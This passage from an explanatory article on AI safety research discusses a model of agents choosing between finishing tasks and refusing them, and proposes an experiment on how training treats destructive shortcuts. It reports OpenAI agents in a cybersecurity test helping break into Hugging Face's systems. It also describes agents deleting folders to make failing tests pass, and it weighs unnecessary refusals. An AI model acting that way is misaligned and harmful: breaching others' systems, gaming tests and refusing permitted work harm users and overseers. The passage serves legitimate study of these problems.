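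The dilemma is harsher in the model than it would be in practice. Its agent can only do the task or refuse, while a real agent could ask the user or propose an alternative, as the leading models in AURA-Eval often did. The model also assumes that refusing a wanted task is as fatal to a copy as breaking a rule, but most users would put up with an occasional unnecessary refusal.

Brennan and colleagues say their results may not apply to language models, which they didn't test. They also discuss a summer 2026 incident in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They say the evidence doesn't establish how the agents came to behave that way.

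### An experiment that would compare the treatments

Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment on an open-weight language model. It would alternate training on human judgements with training in a task-only sandbox, and measure how quickly each undoes the other. That would test how long good conduct lasts, but it wouldn't compare ways of treating a failure. A modified version could do both:

1. Build a set of coding tasks with a tempting destructive shortcut, such as deleting a folder to make a failing test pass.
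2. Train copies of one model that differ only in what follows the shortcut. In one group, the rollout stops and scores −1. In another, it continues and scores −1. A third group masks the rollout, and a fourth leaves the damage out of the score. A control group trains on the same tasks with the shortcut removed.
3. Test every copy on tasks with unfamiliar tools, such as payments or medical records. Vary whether a safe way to finish exists, whether the damage is reversible and whether anyone reviews the action.
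4. Ask each copy how likely the harm is, and compare its estimates with how often the harm happens.

Giving the first two groups the same score separates the effect of stopping from the effect of the penalty. If the groups differ only on coding tasks, they have learned a rule about files. If they also differ on tasks involving payments and medical records, training has changed their attitude to risk more generally. The estimates would show whether a more careful group also knows more about the danger.

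The experiment would need to be fairly large. Researchers would need about 700 test cases per group to distinguish an unsafe rate of 10% from one of 15% by the usual statistical standards. They would also need several training runs of each kind, since runs differ by chance, and would have to create dangerous situations deliberately, because destructive actions can be rare. Vaughan reports a rate of 0.019% for a recent OpenAI model, and detecting even a doubling of that rate would take more than 120,000 cases per group.

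Finally, the researchers could give every copy another round of ordinary task-only training and repeat the tests. A treatment that makes a model careful may be of little use if the next round of training removes the effect.
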